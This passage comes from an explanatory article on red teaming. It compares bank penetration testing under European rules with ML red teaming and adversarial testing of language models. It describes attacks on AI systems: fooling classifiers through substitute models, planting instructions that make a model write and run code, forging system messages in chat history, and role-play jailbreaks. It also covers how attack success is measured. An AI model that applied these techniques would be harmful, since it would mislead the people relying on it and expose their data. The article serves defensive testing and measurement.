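| **Secrecy** | Little or none | Defenders usually know | Only the control team and a few others know |
| **Tests detection and response?** | No | Rarely | Yes |

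A red team will often report fewer flaws than a penetration test because it stops looking for ways in once it has found one. If the bank wants to fix as many faults as possible in its payments website before launch, a penetration test is the better choice. A red team is better for finding out whether a stolen password, a carelessly written script and a dismissed alert could together allow a theft. A test of the website might miss all three.

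By this division, Schell's tiger teams were closer to penetration testers, but usage varies. European law calls its exercises "threat-led penetration testing", although the Commission says in the same regulation that conventional penetration tests often cover a single system and do not assess a full attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology.

### Threat intelligence and ATT&CK

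Red teams use threat intelligence, or evidence about real attackers, to base the test on what criminals and spies are doing. Without it, they tend to use the methods their members enjoy. For the bank, analysts would work out which groups steal from payment systems, how they usually get in and how they avoid notice. They would also search for information about this bank in particular. The European regulation's list of such information includes employees' leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's own, and information for sale on criminal markets.

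MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' methods that gives red and blue teams a common vocabulary. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, compiles it largely from published reports of real intrusions. "Tactics" are an attacker's purposes, such as gaining first access, stealing passwords or moving to another machine, and "techniques" are ways of achieving them. Phishing, for example, is technique T1566 under the initial access tactic, and its entry lists groups that have used it and ways to prevent and detect it.

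The bank's red team might build its attack from the techniques that analysts associate with one gang. Afterwards the blue team can mark which techniques it detected, and a gap such as "we never notice stolen administrator passwords" is specific enough to fix. The catalogue is incomplete, because it can only include behaviour that someone has detected and described. A team can also try fifty techniques separately and still not know whether an attacker could combine any of them to reach the money.

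### The law on testing European banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial institutions to undergo threat-led testing at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees the tests at the most significant banks. The Commission's regulation, in force since July 2025, sets out the details and follows the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to intelligence-led red teaming on live systems.

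The requirement covers banks whose failure could endanger the financial system, as well as large payment companies, the biggest exchanges and some insurers. Authorities can exempt an institution if its risks do not justify a test. Otherwise the process runs roughly as follows:

- **Preparation.** The bank has six months from the authority's notice to submit a document that lists its critical functions, such as payments, and states which ones the test will cover. Its management body and the authority must both approve the document.
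- **Threat intelligence.** An outside provider studies the bank, typically for about four weeks, and proposes attack scenarios. The bank selects at least three. The provider's report must include scenarios that threaten the availability, the integrity and the confidentiality of the bank's systems or data. At most one of those selected may rest on an imagined future threat.
- **Attack.** The red team attacks live systems for at least 12 weeks and reports to the control team and the authority every week. The blue team must not know.
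- **Closure.** The red team has four weeks to submit its report. Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the blue team submits its own and the two sides replay the attack. The bank must later produce a plan for fixing each problem, with its causes and the people responsible.

The law also requires the leader of an external red team to have at least five years of experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other members to have at least two years each. Under DORA, banks that the ECB classes as significant must always use outside testers. Other institutions may use their own employees, but must use outside testers for every third test.

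Much of this limits the bank's influence over the test. A public authority approves the scope, the intelligence report and the attack plan, in line with the Defense Science Board's earlier view that red teams should answer to someone outside the programme they challenge. But the bank still pays the testers and proposes the scope, so the testers are only partly independent.

### Cost, coverage and scope

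Even without delays, such a test takes specialists months, and the bank's senior staff have to manage it in secret alongside their normal jobs. Attacking live systems can also crash them or expose data. The Commission therefore restricts the tests to institutions where the complexity and risk are justified. A company with basic weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, would do better to start with a scan.

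The expense also limits how many attacks a red team can try. Three scenarios may cover a criminal gang, a hostile state and a dishonest employee, but each of these attackers could use many other methods. If the red team never reaches the payment system, the bank can't easily tell whether its defences are good or the testers chose a bad route. Schell's warning applies here too, because next year's testers may find a hole that this year's missed. Real criminals can also wait longer than 12 weeks, and they can bribe or threaten the clerk.

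The result also depends on the agreed scope. If the bank excludes the company that hosts its payment software, the test provides no evidence about an attack through that company. The European rules make such gaps easier to see, because the bank has to explain in writing why it left out any critical function.

Restrictions on a red team weaken the evidence from its failures more than the evidence from its successes. In Eligible Receiver, the ban on secret tools made the NSA's success more worrying, because a much less capable attacker could have done the same. Had the team failed, the Pentagon would have learned little about how its networks would fare against a foreign intelligence service with secret tools.

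## ML red teaming: simulating an attacker from start to finish

The bank's red team tried to move one cent out of the bank. An ML red team works in much the same way, but on a product that contains a learned model. Fabian and Crisp define red teaming at Google as "end-to-end adversarial simulation", in which the team plays an attacker pursuing a specific goal in a specific scenario. The exercise runs from the attacker's first look at the product until the attacker reaches the goal or gives up. The team may or may not need to fool the model along the way.

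### Writing the scenario

In their DEF CON talk, Brunner and colleagues base a scenario on a threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what their goals are, and what capabilities they have. These details narrow the exercise a good deal. A teenager who wants one banned picture online as a joke will probably stop after an evening. A crime group that wants thousands of people to see a fraudulent advert needs a method it can repeat cheaply. A hostile state might spend a year obtaining one employee's password. Any of them could attack the same image filter, but the filter's owners would learn little about the crime group from an exercise that imitates the state.

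The team then works out what this attacker would target, and in what order. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain in *How Google Does It* that Google's team reviews recent research and the places where Google is adding AI to its products, to separate practical attacks from those still too theoretical to carry out. A realistic goal often takes more than one attack, so the team chains several together, as Fabian said in Help Net Security's interview *Google's AI Red Team*. ML exercises can also start slowly, because a published attack on a model often needs more research before it works on a real product, whereas a hacker who finds a flaw in a server can usually try to exploit it at once.

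Red teams are supposed to base their scenarios on threat intelligence. The bank's analysts could study gangs that had robbed other banks. But Fabian told Help Net Security that intelligence about attacks on AI was "still a bit scarce", so the team added its own ideas about what attackers might target in future. In March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt still described real attacks on AI as rare.

### Scope and cost

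Brunner and colleagues make two working assumptions: everything is in scope, and attackers act rationally and economically.

"Everything is in scope" means that the team may take any route to the goal, through the model, the software around it or the staff, but there are still limits on what it may do. Under the rules that Fabian and Rosenblatt describe, Google's team may attack only systems that Google's parent company fully owns and manages. It may not bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and it must never touch real customers' data, even if it finds a way to reach it. Instead, it attacks synthetic accounts that Google sets up for the purpose. As at the bank, these limits leave some real attacks untested, such as bribing a moderator or breaking into a supplier.

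*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that real attackers mostly use simple tactics against ML systems, even though researchers have published many powerful algorithms. An attacker can use gradients to calculate which way to change each pixel of a selfie, but a criminal who can get the same result by cropping the picture has no reason to learn the mathematics.

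Sometimes, though, a mathematical attack on the model is the easier option. Gmail scans attachments with specialised detectors, such as one for PDF files, and a model called Magika helps decide which detector each file goes to. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that hiding malicious code from a specialised detector was harder than changing a few bytes of the file so that Magika mistook its type and sent it to the wrong detector. Google had published the model, so the researchers could work out which bytes to change using an exact copy. With Gmail's permission, they sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and it arrived. But they also had to disguise the file in other ways to get past Gmail's other checks, and one of these disguises could stop some recipients' computers from opening it.

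The assumption that attackers economise fits organised crime best. An employee with a grudge may not care what an attack costs, and a state may pay far more for one person's messages than any criminal could earn from them. Pranksters who hide instructions for AI in web pages are probably not trying to make money.

### Four roles

Brunner and colleagues give the red team four roles in a company. As an adversary, it simulates real attackers so that the company can close the gaps they would use. As a sparring partner, it tests whether the defenders can detect and respond to an attack. As a storyteller, it tells the exercise as an attack narrative, connecting a technical weakness to the harm it could do the business. A report that a gang could show users 4,000 scam adverts is more likely to change a budget than a report that the classifier misreads some images. As a data provider, the team keeps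 records across exercises to help the company judge how well its defences work.

The last two roles can conflict. A good story follows the attack that succeeded, while useful records also include the attacks that failed and the hours spent on them. Managers who hear only the story may overestimate how easily the attack would happen. They may also pay to fix the most dramatic weakness instead of the one attackers are most likely to use.

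### A crime group against an abuse filter

Brunner and colleagues illustrate red teaming with a crime group that runs coordinated attacks to get past an ML-based abuse filter. Fabian and Crisp sketch one method such a group could use, in which someone gets forbidden photos past a social network's filter. The exercise here combines the two examples. The research findings and market prices are real, but all other details are invented.

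A social network runs every uploaded image through a model that blocks scams. From criminal forums and records of past campaigns, the red team's analysts learn that several groups advertise fake investment schemes, put the sales pitch inside an image, buy accounts in bulk and abandon a campaign when it stops making money. The analysts find no evidence that any group has deliberately attacked the model. The team thinks one soon could, and records this in the scenario as a guess. For the scenario, the team invents a gang with five members, $5,000 to spend before the first post, some skill in machine learning and nobody inside the company. The gang's goal is to show users adverts for a fake trading site.

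Next, the team chooses a target. The gang could take over popular accounts with stolen passwords, send its adverts as private messages, or get past the image filter. Stolen accounts reach many people, but their owners complain quickly. The network strictly limits how many strangers a new account can message. The team picks the filter because one working disguise can be reused in thousands of posts.

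If private messages had had no filter and no limit, a gang looking for the easiest method would have used them. The red team should then have done the same and reported that the company had protected one route and left another open. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) lists ignoring easier paths to the same end among the common failures of AI red teams, along with concentrating on the model and speculating about threats without real intelligence about them.

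The gang has no copy of the filter. It could learn what gets blocked by posting images and watching which ones disappear, but a blocked attempt can get the account that made it slowed down or suspended, as Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. They note that earlier research counted blocked and unblocked attempts equally. They designed attacks that triggered between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer blocks, although some of these needed far more attempts in total. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), such stealthy attacks can make millions of unblocked attempts for every hundred blocked ones, and that volume is also a drawback. Even a few hundred blocked attempts are enough to alert defenders, according to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024).

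It takes less effort to practise on a substitute model first, as the attacker does in the example by Fabian and Crisp. In their work on Magika, Nasr and colleagues measured how much this lowers the attacker's success rate. Changing ten bytes of a file fooled the real model 90 percent of the time when they used that model as a guide, and 35 percent of the time when they used a single substitute. The success rate was much higher for files that fooled several substitutes at once, and with enough substitutes it approached that of the direct attack. Keeping a model secret therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. The single substitute had the same design as the real model and similar training data, so an attacker who had to guess both would probably do worse.

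The gang also needs accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025, vendors charged a worldwide average of $0.08 to get a fake Meta account through the text-message check at registration, and $0.10 for X or Instagram. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and over 90 percent with another. At ten cents a try with no refunds, a working account would cost about 48 cents from the worse provider and 11 cents from the better one.

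Buying accounts from these vendors would fund them, so our red team registers 50 synthetic accounts through the ordinary sign-up page and uses the market price in its calculations. It posts ten disguised adverts from each account, which only other synthetic accounts can see. The filter lets 20 of the 500 adverts through, so the attack's success rate is 4 percent.

Nobody has warned the blue team. Six hours in, an automatic alert flags dozens of new accounts linking to one website. An analyst suspends half of them as ordinary spam and closes the case. No one tells the engineers who maintain the filter, so they don't learn that someone has found a way past it.

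The red team has logged everything it did, as Google's rules of engagement also require. According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, such a log protects the testers and the live systems by leaving a trail for auditors, lets defenders tell the exercise from a real attack, and allows both sides to compare notes afterwards. Here the comparison shows that the alert worked and that the analyst's decision was reasonable for spam. The failure was that the spam analysts and the filter's engineers had no procedure for sharing what they knew.

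The report describes the attack from the gang's point of view and marks which parts rest on intelligence and which on guesses. It must also recommend a response and, given the gang's budget, should consider options besides the obvious one of retraining the filter.

### The attacker's arithmetic

All the amounts in this calculation are invented. A gang makes *N* posts. Each has a probability *p* of getting past the filter, and each one that does so brings in *v* dollars on average. The gang pays a fixed cost *F* for preparation, such as training the substitute model, and a further cost *c* for every post. The campaign pays when:

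*N* · *p* · *v* > *F* + *N* · *c*

Dividing by *N* · *v* gives the success rate that the gang has to beat:

*p* > (*F*/*N* + *c*) / *v*

Suppose *N* is 100,000, *v* is $2, *F* is $5,000 and *c* is $0.01. Preparation then costs five cents a post, and posting costs another cent. Each post that gets through earns $2, so the gang breaks even at a success rate of 3 percent. A filter that stops 96 percent of these adverts still leaves the gang with a profit of $2,000.

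The gang pays one cent per post if each account costs ten cents and lasts for ten posts. If the network starts suspending suspicious accounts after two posts, with no change to the model, the cost per post rises to $0.05 and the break-even success rate to 5 percent. At a success rate of 4 percent, the gang then takes in $8,000, spends $10,000 and loses $2,000.

Stopping the campaign early hurts the gang even more. If the blue team shuts it down after 10,000 posts, with *c* still at one cent, the preparation alone costs 50 cents a post, and the gang needs a success rate of 25.5 percent to break even. Against this gang, it might be worth setting up the missing procedure between the spam analysts and the engineers before fixing the filter.

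The calculation leaves out several factors. The gang could reuse its substitute model in another campaign, or sell its disguises, which would spread the fixed cost over more posts. The filter's engineers might block the disguise halfway through a campaign. The red team can also only roughly estimate *v*, because it doesn't know how many people who see a fake advert lose money.

Nasr and colleagues had a similar aim when they worked with Google on a defence for Gmail. They tried to make the model harder to fool until it was no longer the weakest part of the system. They did not try to make it impossible to fool, which researchers have failed to do for more than a decade. Against the version that Google deployed, an attacker with ample resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. That is a large improvement, but the imaginary scammers would still make a lot of money at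 that rate. Whether the defence deters people who send malicious files depends on how much each delivered file is worth to them, which the researchers did not estimate.

### Planning backwards from the harm

Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 generative AI products by early 2025, describes its operations in five parts. The system is what the team tests, from a single model to a finished product. The actor is the person the team imitates. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the stages of the attack and the methods used in each. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, and the impact is the harm that results.

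In the social network exercise, the system includes the upload page, the filter, the account checks and the analysts, and the actor is the gang. Its TTPs include practising on a substitute and posting from bulk accounts. Weaknesses include a filter that certain disguises can fool and the lack of a procedure between two groups of staff. The impact is that people lose money to a fake trading site.

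Microsoft's team starts with the impact and plans backwards, because the harm a weakness can do depends on the product around it. If a product can open medical records, testers might start with "a stranger reads a patient's records" and then ask which parts of the product can reach the records, what would make those parts release them, and how an outsider could cause that. Testers who start with their favourite attack instead may spend weeks proving that the model obeys hidden instructions before asking who would be hurt. The drawback of starting with the impact is that testers will look only for harms that somebody thought of at the start.

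In one operation, the team combined several weaknesses to reach users' private data. It got a model to reveal some of the product's internal functions, planted instructions that led the model to write code that used those functions, and had the product run the code. A tester who checked only the model's answers might have recorded the first step as a minor leak of technical detail and stopped there.

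The same pattern appears in later work on AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on a year of operations against them. In many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first got the agent to disclose how it was built, often just by asking. Other attacks advanced in small steps, none of which looked suspicious on its own. Microsoft concludes that testing the model alone will not reveal these multi-step attacks.

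An attack chain can also include ordinary software flaws. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a banking chatbot that a team from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, attacked before its launch. The team found an exposed entry point and used SQL injection to take control of the database server. It also noticed that the application sent each chat's history back to the bank in an easily edited form, so the testers inserted false messages that appeared to come from the system. The model accepted them as part of the conversation, and the team was able to make unauthorised changes to accounts. A tester who only typed questions into the chat window would probably have missed both the database flaw and the editable history.

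### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, divides the work into a standard sequence of eight phases in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described each phase when a draft came out for public comment in July. The table applies the phases to the social network exercise.

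| Phase | Contents, according to NeuralTrust | In the social network exercise |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | Objectives, mix of skills, rules of engagement | Write the scenario and rule out bribery |
| **Reconnaissance** | Clues about the target's design, behaviour and defences | Find out what the filter usually blocks |
| **Attack surface mapping** | Every point where someone can reach or influence the system | List uploads, private messages and accounts |
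| **Exploitation** | The attacks themselves | Post the disguised adverts |
| **Persistence** | Whether a compromise lasts beyond one session and can spread to restricted actions | See whether the accounts and the disguise still work a week later |
| **Impact assessment** | What the attack exposed, how far the damage extends, how severe it is | Estimate how many users would see the adverts and lose money |
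| **Reporting** | Reproducible scores, and explanations for different readers | Write the narrative and compare logs with the blue team |
| **Remediation** | New detection rules, and repeat tests based on successful attacks | Suspend accounts sooner, then run the attack again |

Microsoft's team starts from impact, whereas OWASP assesses it in the sixth phase. A team can do both by deciding during planning which harm it is worried about, then measuring near the end what harm it achieved. OWASP also gives remediation its own phase, which makes it harder for a team to report a striking attack and leave before the weaknesses are addressed.

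A more important difference from Google's definition is that the manual's eight phases do not depend on a particular attacker. A team could complete them all by trying every attack it knows, without knowing who would carry out those attacks or why. Some of the scores that NeuralTrust mentions, such as attack success rate (the share of attempts that work), suit that kind of broad testing better than a scenario about a single gang. The phases put the work in a sensible order, but a team still needs a scenario to simulate an attacker.

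Published research rarely covers the whole sequence. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about classic ones. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component, but none reported a preparation stage with the organisation under test, a scan of its systems or an attack on its conventional software. None of the classic papers reported an attack on an AI component. Companies publish few of their operations in full, so academic papers may be a poor guide to what companies do, but people who learned red teaming from these papers would have seen few complete examples.

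### Where the method fails

As with the bank's test, the expense limits a company to a few scenarios. The fake trading adverts reveal little about the stalkers, political propagandists and account thieves that the social network also has to worry about. The results also go out of date. Fabian and Crisp recommend that teams try new techniques on products they have already tested, which adds to the work each year.

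The simulated attacker is also partly a guess. Microsoft based its first list of ways that agents fail, published in April 2025, largely on interviews, threat modelling and early experience. After a year of operations, its testers had confirmed some of the predictions, disproved others and found failures that nobody had expected. This is a good reason to write guesses down and check them. But the corrections came from Microsoft's own testing, so they are better evidence of which attacks work than of which ones criminals will choose.

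A red team can't easily measure how often a defence fails. In the invented exercise, 20 of 500 adverts got through. Even if each post were an independent trial, the true rate could plausibly lie between 2.6 and 6.1 percent. That range includes both break-even points, so the team couldn't be confident that the gang would make a profit in either case. The trials also weren't independent, because the posts shared a disguise the team had chosen for its success against a substitute. The 4 percent figure describes one gang using one trick, and the filter might stop nearly all other scams or miss half of them.

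Finally, a simulated attacker won't reveal failures that need no attacker. The filter might delete a cancer charity's photographs, or let scams through in a language its training data barely covered. Nobody has to plan these failures, so the three scenario questions don't lead to them. Microsoft's scheme partly avoids this problem by letting the actor be an ordinary user who runs into trouble by accident, although that stretches the idea of an adversary. Fabian and Crisp keep the narrower definition and treat red teaming as one tool among several, including penetration testing, quality assurance and security audits. They expect a product's engineers to do their own adversarial testing of its parts.

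## Adversarial testing: checking for individual rule violations

Adversarial testing takes one rule at a time and looks for inputs that make a model break it. Fabian and Crisp call it "more atomic" than red teaming. It suits the separate parts of a product, and the tester doesn't have to decide who the attacker is or what they want. Suppose the webmail service has a rule that its writing assistant must not draft fraudulent emails. To test the rule, its engineers would:

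1. write the rule precisely enough for two people to apply it in the same way
2. collect or generate requests that might lead the assistant to break it
3. run the requests
4. grade each output as a violation or not
5. calculate the attack success rate, or share of attempts that work
6. fix the failures and test again

Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* sets out a similar workflow. It distinguishes openly adversarial requests, such as "write a phishing email from a bank", from those that seem innocent. A criminal could get an equally useful email by asking for a reminder to customers that their accounts will close tonight unless they log in.

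### Two experiments from 2022

Two influential papers from 2022 called this kind of testing "red teaming". The first, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), automated the whole process. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive language checked the answers. In the simplest version, the researchers prompted the first model with little more than "List of questions to ask someone" and collected half a million questions. The checker flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7 percent.

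The researchers then trained the question-writing model further, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. Its attack success rate rose above 40 percent, more than ten times the earlier rate, but it was mostly exploiting one weakness repeatedly: 78 percent of its questions now contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

For the second paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) hired 324 American crowdworkers to try to get Anthropic's models to say harmful things in conversation. The workers made 38,961 attempts and rated their own success from 0 to 4. By those ratings, they succeeded about 35 percent of the time. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no clear trend. The models that were hardest to attack generated sixteen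 replies each time and kept only the two least harmful, but they often stayed harmless by being evasive.

Neither team simulated a particular attacker, and the large number of attempts did not guarantee variety. About 50 of Anthropic's workers produced about 80 percent of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed sum for every five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some filled in a template that asked for insults beginning with different letters. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models were trained partly on code. Staff who attacked the models informally also succeeded by asking the model to play a malevolent character, a method missing from the published data.

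### Writing the rule

The rule "The assistant must not help with fraud" is too vague to test. The grader has to decide whether the assistant may explain how phishing works, or write a fake phishing email for a company that wants to train its staff.

Researchers often leave decisions about what counts as harm to someone else. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming language models. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever their grading software counted as harmful.

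A model can look dangerous for answering permitted questions if the test prompts don't match the rule they are meant to violate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. They judged only one of the ten prompts about political activities to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. The earlier study had reported a success rate above 80 percent for that category and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy.

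The rule should also specify whether it forbids complying with a request or producing something that could do harm. If the writing assistant produces a phishing email so clumsy that nobody would believe it, it has complied but probably hasn't helped a criminal. Wan and colleagues used both standards in their grading. For weapons and hacking, they counted any answer that gave steps, even if the steps wouldn't work, but for fake news they required a story that could plausibly cause harm. This is a sensible compromise, but applying only one standard would give a different success rate for the same outputs.

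### Choosing the inputs

Google suggests writing a few dozen examples for each category by hand, using software to generate more, and checking that the results vary in wording, length and topic. Very toxic language makes a poor test because existing safety features will probably catch it.

Test inputs also become less informative once they are public, because developers can train a model to refuse them. A good score may then show only that the model has learned those particular attacks. The most popular attack sets are also quite narrow. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two of them with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a set resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This evidence is limited because most users aren't attackers. Checking whether the sets resemble real attacks would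 require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

### Grading the outputs

A test with thousands of outputs usually needs automatic grading. The simplest method searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that" and counts any reply without one as a success for the attacker. Other methods use a classifier trained on harmful text or an LLM prompted to act as a judge.

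These methods can give very different results. Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic graders to the same 1,040 responses from two older Llama models, and the measured success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent. One grader made Llama 2 look more vulnerable, though that difference could have been due to chance. Another made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, mainly because it misclassified refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons as harmful answers. One of the researchers labelled the responses by hand and found little difference between the models.

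Human reviewers also disagree with each other. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate a sample of the crowdworkers' conversations and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Agreement was 0.32 for ratings from 0 to 4, and 0.55 at best when they reduced the ratings to yes or no.

Evidence on the reliability of LLM judges is mixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automatic graders matched human labels little better than chance on 6,642 outputs. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, in a sample of 80. Both results may be right, because the first study labelled only outputs that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals and kept many of the hard cases. But those hard cases largely determine the attack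 success rate when most attacks fail.

The subject also affects how reliable automatic grading is. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team finds LLM judges adequate for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where the team calls in experts. Google's guide, however, gives hate speech as an example of a loosely defined category in which automatic grading may be inaccurate and people should check the uncertain cases.

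Even a fairly good grader can distort the result when violations are rare. The measured success rate should be about

*measured rate* = *t* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true rate, *t* is the share of real violations that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Suppose the writing assistant breaks its rule in 20 of 1,000 outputs, and the grader catches 90 percent of violations but wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless outputs. It will report 18 real violations and 49 false ones, for a measured rate of 6.7 percent instead of 2 percent. If the engineers then halve the true rate, the measured rate falls only to about 5.9 percent, and they may conclude that their fix barely worked.

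Some attacks benefit from these mistakes more than others. An attack that generates many outputs and stops when the grader flags one gives the grader more chances to raise a false alarm, which then counts as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate before correcting for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

### One attempt or hundreds

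Many papers report "attack success rate" as the share of goals that an attacker reaches after several attempts, although the phrase suggests the share of attempts that work. The two figures can differ greatly because LLM output is partly random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which researchers reported 89 percent success for their own method and 31 percent for a rival. For each goal, the researchers collected 392 responses with their own method and picked the most promising, but collected only one with the rival. If a prompt works 1 percent of the time, at least one of 392 independent attempts will work with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent.

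Chouldechova and colleagues also tried simply repeating prompts, using the same 160 that they had criticised for including permitted questions. They sent each prompt unchanged 50 times to an older Llama model, with the randomness turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 percent of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the study that the prompts came from had reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different grader. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts per goal.

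### Fixing the failures

After a test, developers can retrain the model, change its standing instructions or add a filter. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe "break-fix cycles", in which Microsoft repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 language models before release.

If developers train the model on the prompts it failed, those prompts can no longer show whether it has learned the rule. Developers need to keep some attacks out of training, preferably including kinds the model hasn't seen. They also need to include legitimate requests in each round of testing, because a writing assistant that refuses every message about money will produce few scams but also won't help a customer chase an unpaid invoice.

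### Scale's test of cyber misuse

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes an example of current practice. In September 2026, Scale, a company that sells this kind of testing to AI labs, businesses and public bodies, ran 1,849 human-written prompts against six models. The prompts covered eight types of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate.

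An LLM judge counted a response as a violation if it served an offensive rather than defensive purpose and was specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44 percent of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16 percent, and the best two below 1 percent.

Scale's general scoring method is more detailed than that yes-or-no judgement. Graders first score what the user asked for without seeing the response, because a harmless response can make the request look innocent and a dangerous one can make it look malicious. They then score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. Working code brings the user closer than an explanation of an attack does, because the user only has to choose a target and doesn't have to write the code.

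The two scores together determine how serious the failure is. Providing a working vulnerability scanner is a medium-level failure if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. This matters in cybersecurity because most people who ask security questions are defenders, who need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

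Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models differ and need testing, but modest grading errors can't explain the gap between 44 percent and 1 percent. The ranking of the best two models could easily depend on the judge, though. Each test was a single message, whereas Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, because attackers use them that way. The percentages therefore compare the models' responses to one set of requests and don't estimate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

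### What a clean result proves

Suppose the engineers run 1,000 requests and the writing assistant never breaks its rule. The true failure rate might still be above zero. If each request independently has a probability *p* of producing a violation, the probability of seeing none in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

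(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3 percent. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the bound as about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warns that such a trial doesn't show that the drug never causes that side effect.

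Even at a failure rate of 0.3 percent, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95 percent, of succeeding at least once. This follows from the definition of the bound, which is the rate at which 1,000 attempts by a tester or an attacker would produce at least one failure 95 percent of the time.

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, and larger tests can rule out more:

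| Requests with no violations | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate | Attacker's chance in 1,000 attempts if the true rate equals the bound | Chance that the test misses a true rate of 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 percent | Almost 100 percent | 90 percent |
| 520 | 0.57 percent | 99.7 percent | 59 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.30 percent | 95 percent | 37 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.10 percent | 63 percent | 5 percent |
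| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 26 percent | Less than 0.01 percent |

Passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular test set, is good evidence that a model fails less than 1 percent of the time, but a test of that size would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Kaur concludes that existing tests are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

These calculations assume independent requests, but many test sets contain variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one variation, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 40 templates, 25 variations of each and a correlation of 0.1, a test of 1,000 prompts provides as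 much evidence as about 294 independent ones, which raises the bound from 0.3 percent to roughly 1 percent.

Companies rarely publish enough information for readers to make such corrections. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found just one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Anthropic had reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a stock refusal on four of 328 prompts. But it had collected five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers could not calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

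Developers can learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce forbidden output, not just whether it did so once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found that many prompts that seemed to fail had a small chance of succeeding. They used the most dangerous prompts in a small sample to predict how dangerous the worst prompt would be in a much larger one. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is useful for a company that expects millions of users, but the method assumes that later queries will come from the same source as the test queries.

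### Attackers who adapt

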